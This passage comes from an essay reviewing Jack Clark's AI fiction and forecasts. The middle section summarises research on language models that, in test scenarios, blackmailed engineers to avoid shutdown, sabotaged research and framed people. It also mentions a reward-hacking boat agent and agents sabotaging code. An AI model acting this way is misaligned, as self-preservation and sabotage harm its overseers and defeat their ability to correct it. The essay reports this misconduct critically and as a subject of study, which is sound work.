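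In the story, the Sentience Accords require every synthetic human that has spoken to a superhuman intelligence to go into escrow rather than return home, and to live there until its context window runs out. These copies spend the time comparing what they heard. One says that the machine spoke of flowers and that it now has a memory of something impossible. Another wonders whether the place is a kind of hell and says, "We have spoken to god and been deemed unworthy." A third says that for the machine there is neither death nor life, "only presence", and concludes, "We are the same."

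The escrow is probably a quarantine, since a copy could carry whatever the machine put into it. But the narrator calls one of these speakers a "human", and if that is right, people have protected themselves by making someone else take the risk and then locking that person up. The therapist machines of issue 480 also change the minds of those who talk to them, but they are trying to help and auditors can correct them, whereas no one can safely audit the conversation in this story.

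Clark's inspiration note suggests he means this seriously, as it includes the idea that conversations between people and advanced machines will be inherently very difficult to structure safely. He offers no such support for the affairs, the hell or the date.

### Whether fiction about AI changes AI

There is experimental evidence that the text AI models are trained on changes how they behave, and some of it concerns fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved badly in certain tests. In these invented scenarios, an AI system that learns it will be shut down might blackmail an engineer to prevent it.

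The researchers concluded that the models' safety training had a gap. It was mostly ordinary chat, with no practice at using tools to act independently. In an unfamiliar situation, a model therefore fell back on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The researchers think the model "most likely" picked up its expectations from science fiction.

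To test the idea, they had a model write new, clearly fictional stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They trained a base model, which had only been through pretraining, on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts. They trained a comparison model without the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, although the stories weren't written to cover those situations.

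A larger experiment used about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, whose characters show what the researchers call good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration explains their thinking. Adding these stories to the other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. With a large set of documents about the constitution and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though that drop can't be attributed to the stories alone.

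Some other training data was more efficient than fiction. When the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests, its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that gave thoughtful ethical reasons for refusing brought it down to about 3 per cent. Just 3 million tokens of good advice to users facing ethical dilemmas did as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger. Explaining the reasons for good conduct seems to matter a great deal, and stories may work partly because a narrator can explain them. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories are necessary, and that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

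The experiment shows that adding good stories helps, but it is weaker evidence that bad stories caused the trouble, because the researchers didn't remove the science fiction from the original training data to see what happened. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) gives a blunter public version of the finding, quoting the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The wider problem also persisted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

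Ed Finn, the founding director of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, welcomed the idea of using fiction to improve models' behaviour. His *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) argues that people and models both have an "imagination diet", and that developers have been training their models on *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. He compares this to parents telling toddlers about every bad decision in human history. He thinks removing hateful text from the training data isn't enough, because models also need examples of robots behaving well. He sees the constitution as a statement of values and the stories as practice in applying them. But no set of stories can cover every dilemma, and he doesn't expect a conscience to be any easier to instil in machines than in people.

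Nobody seems to have connected this research with Tech Tales, even though Clark co-founded Anthropic, which carried it out. His stories are on the open web, so models may well have been trained on them, but they would make up a tiny part of the training data. If all 482 issues had ended with a 700-word story, the stories would total roughly 450,000 tokens, about 3 per cent of the smaller set that Anthropic used. Many of them would also be poor training material by Finn's standard, especially the one about Mind Hacking.

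The closest link is thematic. In "Playing acausal games against the enemy", which came out three months before Anthropic's results, essays about elevators alter how machines deal with one another. In Anthropic's experiment, stories, often about ordinary difficult conversations, altered how often a model resorted to blackmail. But Anthropic's researchers chose the lesson and could read the stories themselves.

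## Stories of a good outcome, and Clark's own forecasts

Anthropic trained its models on stories in which AI systems behave well. The AI systems in Clark's most hopeful stories of 2026 also behave well, but they stay in the background. He is more interested in what happens to families, jobs and children's games once AI has solved the hard problems.

### "As I Lay Dreaming"

In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) introduced this story as an attempt to think through what a positive singularity might look like. It is well over a thousand words long, longer than any story in issues 473 to 482, and much of it is dialogue. The title adapts William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, a novel about a family taking a dead mother to her grave.

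A couple have a young son and a dying daughter. The father tells the boy that people know how to put his sister to sleep but aren't yet smart enough to wake her. The next day he drives her to the Life Center. In the parking lot he imagines running away with her until his feet bleed, or leaving her on the asphalt and running into traffic. Then he carries her inside, says goodbye under a many-armed robot hanging from the ceiling, and leaves the room.

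Years pass. The mother has nightmares that her daughter is cold. Meanwhile the Uplift begins, and the machines learn to wake suspended mice, then monkeys, pigs and finally people. One of the "overminds" sends the parents a treatment plan and asks for their consent. Their son, now a young adult, has to hold them up as they walk in to see her. She is still a child, and she laughs at how old they look.

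The cure works, so the outcome could hardly be better for this family, but they have still lost most of a childhood together, and the brother barely remembers his sister. Other people have lost more, because Clark's positive singularity still includes wars. He mentions in passing that none reached the family's part of the world, and that the family got through the "financial upheavals" without going hungry.

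People do very little to bring about the cure beyond looking after the sleepers, waiting, and saying yes. Even the consent is limited, because the parents can't judge the treatment and have no real alternative. "Overminds" is also the name for the machines in "Never Meet The Sun Directly", where a personal conversation with one can ruin a marriage. In this story, a family trusts a personal message from one with their daughter's life, and Clark never explains what made that safe.

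His inspiration note is unusually personal, mentioning putting his children to bed and having visions of them while travelling. Ten days after the issue came out, The News International's *Anthropic's Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026) quoted him saying "I am worried for my kids" if society doesn't seriously discuss what AI's advances mean.

### A workshop for cute robots

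"The Magical Realism Robot Workshop for Sick Kids", from issue 478, is set in 2035. Its narrator designs funny robots for children in hospital, a job nobody expected to exist. Healthcare has improved, robots are cheap, and people have started to spend time making frightening places kinder.

The designers send their prototypes to parks, farmers' markets and school gates to see what children like, so ducks in thick-rimmed glasses walk around American towns saying "I'm walking here" in fake New York accents. The successful designs go to the hospitals, where a teddy bear the size of a toddler takes a child's hand on the way to the doctor and giraffes walk beside the gurneys. Some of the old people assume they have dementia but say they don't mind.

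Children still arrive on gurneys, and the narrator mentions morgues and orphanages, so plenty of suffering remains after the Uplift. The job also looks less secure than the narrator thinks. He admits that machines could design the robots, and says people are valuable because they can work out what a child will find funny. But the designers learn this by watching how children react, and a machine could do that too.

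Clark makes a better argument for such work outside the story. In *Bangkok*, an interview for the IMF's magazine, Bhatt asked him what advantage people would keep over machines. Clark answered that people strongly prefer to deal with other people, especially in education and health care. He said he would send his own children to a human school even if a robot school got better results.

The story only half fits this answer, since a robot holds the child's hand and the people are back in the workshop. Clark may simply like the idea of the bear. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), he told economist Tyler Cowen that he was annoyed he couldn't yet buy a talking toy for his child, who was almost two. He wanted it for short stretches, while he did the dishes or made dinner.

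The new work that Clark has actually seen is much closer to machine hermeneutics than to designing ducks. In the Oxford lecture that fills most of issue 458, he describes Anthropic's staff moving into a "verification layer", where they check what large numbers of AI agents have produced.

### "City Race" and its inhabitants

In the story from issue 479, children are competing by the 2040s to build and run cities on a simulated planet. Each game covers about a century and uses a slice of the Dyson swarm's output. Hundreds of thousands of simulated people live and die in each game. Some do well under a careful owner. Others live in squalor, or grow old while their town's economy declines, "casualties of the successes of others".

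When the game ends, each child must spend a day living in every city on the planet. The winners enjoy what they built and then walk through the towns their success ruined, while the losers live in their own failing towns before touring the more successful ones. The adults think it is good for children to learn "what it meant to be gods, before they became adults".

This is a rich and thoughtful society, with time to teach its children about power, but the game it uses may harm the simulated people in it. The designers limit each simulated mind so that it can't become sophisticated enough to count as a Conscious Entity, which keeps the game legal. The game is harmless only if minds below that limit can't suffer. Sophistication may be the wrong thing to measure, since most people think a mouse can feel pain even though its mind isn't sophisticated.

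If the limit works, nobody in the broken towns feels anything, and the children are visiting a kind of theatre, though they could still learn from it as readers learn from novels. But the lesson works better when the misery seems more real, so the designers have a reason to make the inhabitants as lifelike as the law allows. If the limit doesn't work, each game makes a great many people live miserable lives so that a few children can feel sorry for a day. The rules don't seem to change afterwards, so the next round will presumably ruin more towns.

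Clark told Cowen that he agonises over AI consciousness and that his stories are often his way of grappling with it. He said that people may turn out to be bystanders to "what in the future will seem like a great crime". He compared experiments on the AI systems of the time to experiments on potatoes, but said that there is a line past which the systems become more like monkeys. The designers of "City Race" are trying to keep their citizens from crossing that line.

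The game may have come from Clark's own interests. In the same interview, he said he loved complex simulation games and was using Claude to write a detailed simulation of a paperclip factory, partly as a joke. He thought hardly anyone had put real AI agents inside such games because it took too much computing power. A Dyson swarm would provide enough computing power to do it.

### From pessimist to optimist

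In the interview with Cowen, recorded in March 2025 and released that May, Clark called himself a technological pessimist who had become an optimist through "repeated beatings over the head of scale". AI systems given more computing power and data had kept doing things much sooner than he had expected.

Clark was still cautious about the economy. When Cowen asked how fast the United States would be growing in ten years, Clark said 3 to 5 per cent a year, while others were predicting 20 or 30. He expected AI to transform a small part of the economy quickly but stall in the physical world. He had just read a paper in which robot hands succeeded 60 per cent of the time, and he said he wouldn't let a robot butler with that record hold his baby. He acknowledged that he might be underestimating AI again.

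By October 2025 he sounded more alarmed. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. It begins with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature". He based this partly on tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He compared this to a hammer saying "I am a hammer, how interesting!" as it comes off a factory line.

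Clark was afraid for two main reasons. First, AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. In 2016, he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written about an AI that kept setting its boat on fire and driving in circles in a racing game, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Second, AI systems were starting to write parts of their successors. Clark was still optimistic about making AI work for people, but said success wasn't certain.

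In a preamble, Clark added that his feelings and policy ideas don't depend on whether AI systems are self-aware. He considers a system that nobody can fully explain or predict frightening either way. In the fiction, by contrast, a machine's consciousness determines its legal status, and the morality of "City Race" depends on whether its citizens can feel.

### The dispute with David Sacks

Ingram (2025), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, noted that the speech reached no firm conclusion about how imminent the danger was. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected to the speech and accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which here means frightening the public to get rules that protect a big company from smaller rivals. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting startups, and warned that regulation would make it harder for the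 United States to compete with China.

Amodei replied for the company about a week later. He said it agreed with the administration on many points of AI policy, and that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups. The wider suspicion is harder to dispel, because a company that sells AI gains when people believe that AI is enormously powerful. But Clark asked for rather modest rules in the speech. He wanted the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misaligned systems. In the interview with Bhatt a year later, he still wanted mandatory transparency about safety and security first, and more specific rules later.

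His early fiction is some evidence that the fear is sincere. In 2016 and 2017, years before Anthropic existed, he was writing about machines that watch and manipulate people, though he was already working for OpenAI. When Axios asked about his motives in 2026, he said the aim had always been to "tell the whole story", which sometimes meant risks and sometimes abundance (quoted in PJ Media, 2026).

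### AI systems that build their successors

In *Import AI 455*, published in May 2026, Clark (2026) gave one of his fears, a frontier model able to train its own successor without human help, about a 60 per cent chance of coming true by the end of 2028. He put the chance for 2027 at 30 per cent. He called this a reluctant view, and said he was trying to analyse coldly something that had long seemed like "a science fiction ghost story".

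Clark begins the essay's argument with coding. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score had risen from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. In 2022 AI systems could work alone on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and by 2026 they could handle tasks that take about 12 hours. Much of AI research consists of jobs of that size, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. Clark argued that progress in the field comes mostly from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so an AI could advance it without many original ideas.

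Some of the evidence was weaker. When AI agents tried to improve small language models through further training, they scored 25 to 28 per cent, while human researchers scored 51 per cent. Clark also thought some creativity would be necessary, and he hadn't yet seen AI systems show it in a major way. That was why he preferred 2028 to 2027. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he wrote, the current approach to AI probably has some fundamental deficiency.

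He illustrated the danger with a calculation. If a method for aligning AI is 99.9 per cent accurate and each generation of AI builds the next, accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 61 per cent after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, so it is more of a warning than a forecast. Still, the happy ending of "As I Lay Dreaming" depends on someone having solved this problem, and the story skips the years when that happened.

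In October 2026, in issue 476, Clark changed his mind about the year and now thought it more likely that full recursive self-improvement would become possible in 2027, though he gave no new percentage. His reason was TasteVal, a test of how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results. The best model clearly beat a baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt, and frontier models' ability had been doubling every three months. The test gives the AI a fixed problem, so it doesn't show whether AI can choose good problems, but Clark had also seen AI systems make creative-looking breakthroughs in mathematics since the spring.

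| Date of statement | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | US economy grows 3 to 5 per cent a year | Ten years ahead |
| May 2026 | A frontier model can train its own successor | About 60 per cent likely by the end of 2028 |
| May 2026 | People and an AI system make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize | April 2027 |
| May 2026 | Companies run by AI earn tens of millions of dollars | November 2027 |
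| May 2026 | Two-legged robots do useful work alongside tradespeople | April 2028 |
| October 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely 2027 than 2028 |
| October 2026 | US economy reaches $44 trillion, if AI keeps improving and spreads fast | 2030 |

The forecasts for the Nobel Prize, the companies and the robots come from the Oxford lecture. Clark also made predictions about himself there, including that by November 2027 he expects to spend more time reading science fiction an AI has written for him than ordinary science fiction. He had already let an AI write the speech of an AI character in his own fiction that May.

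### The lecture in Bangkok

In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) printed the lecture he gave at the IMF's annual meetings on 17 October. He told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity had begun, meaning that science and technology were starting to move too fast for people to keep up.

His best evidence was a new test called TheoPhysEval, for which physicists wrote 50 unpublished problems. GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties and rejected some of the official answers as wrong. The physicists checked and found subtle errors in several of their answers. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. Clark thinks success in frontier science is a sign of creativity, which he had found missing in May.

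He then described a world in which ten million human scientists direct a billion virtual ones. Anthropic's modelling suggested that the US economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI could do a broad range of tasks and spread quickly. *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a report by the Chinese news service 财联社, put the economy's current size at slightly over $30 trillion. Reaching $44 trillion would require growth of roughly 10 per cent a year, about double the top of the range he had given Cowen. The comparison is rough, because the new figure is for one fast scenario and Cowen had asked for a best estimate.

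Clark ended the lecture by asking for "unusual and serious rules" and for restraint, which he called people's hardest and noblest quality. He wanted the strictest human oversight for biology, and said AI companies would have to decide how closely to supervise research done by AI. He also said people need to develop the technology slowly and deliberately.

This is firmer than what he said in Oxford in May, when he thought an orderly slowdown would probably be good but described companies and countries as locked in competition. In September, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reported that he saw slowing down as something no company could manage alone. That describes the race fairly, but it is also a convenient view for a company near the front. In the lecture, Clark asked for restraint without naming anything Anthropic would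 give up.

### What Clark stands to gain

According to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile, Clark joined the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in September 2026 with a fortune of $15.5 billion. By November Forbes had raised its estimate to $21.3 billion. When he spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was preparing to go public the following month, at a valuation that 财联社 reported as about $1.5 trillion.

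A lecture telling bankers that AI will remake the world economy is very good publicity for such a sale. The published text mentions that Clark co-founded Anthropic but doesn't mention the sale or his shares. In his preface for newsletter readers, he said he takes his responsibility extremely seriously and is trying to be "clear about my own culpability", which he called a permanent work in progress.

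"Culpability" is a strong word for a founder to use about himself, and it makes the preface more than a routine disclosure, but it doesn't make his forecasts more reliable. Readers can check the test scores he cites independently. They have more reason to be careful with the $44 trillion figure, which came from his own company's model.

### Where the stories and the speeches part

The hopeful stories show many of the benefits Clark talks about in public. In Bangkok he promised longer and healthier lives, and he had told Cowen that his child might live to between 130 and 150. The story of the sleeping girl is an extreme version of that hope. The hospital robots fit his forecast of useful two-legged robots by 2028, since their story is set several years later. Even the timing of the Uplift is plausible by his own forecasts, since AI systems that start building their successors in 2027 or 2028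 could well transform society by 2030.

The fiction is harsher about who gets hurt. In Bangkok, Clark concentrated on benefits and promised to write more about the risks later, whereas "As I Lay Dreaming" has wars and "City Race" is full of ruined towns. His essay in issue 455 comes closest to the game's lesson. In it, he warns of an economy with a lot of capital and few workers, and doubts that markets will direct scarce computing power to where it does the most good. The workshop story does not explain who pays for the giraffes.

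The biggest difference from Clark's speeches is that nobody in these three stories slows AI down or argues about whether to. In the speeches, a good outcome depends on governments and companies making difficult choices, and on someone being willing to slow down. The family just hears from the machines one day that the cure is ready. The nearest thing to restraint is the limit on the minds in "City Race", and the adults there give up very little by imposing it.
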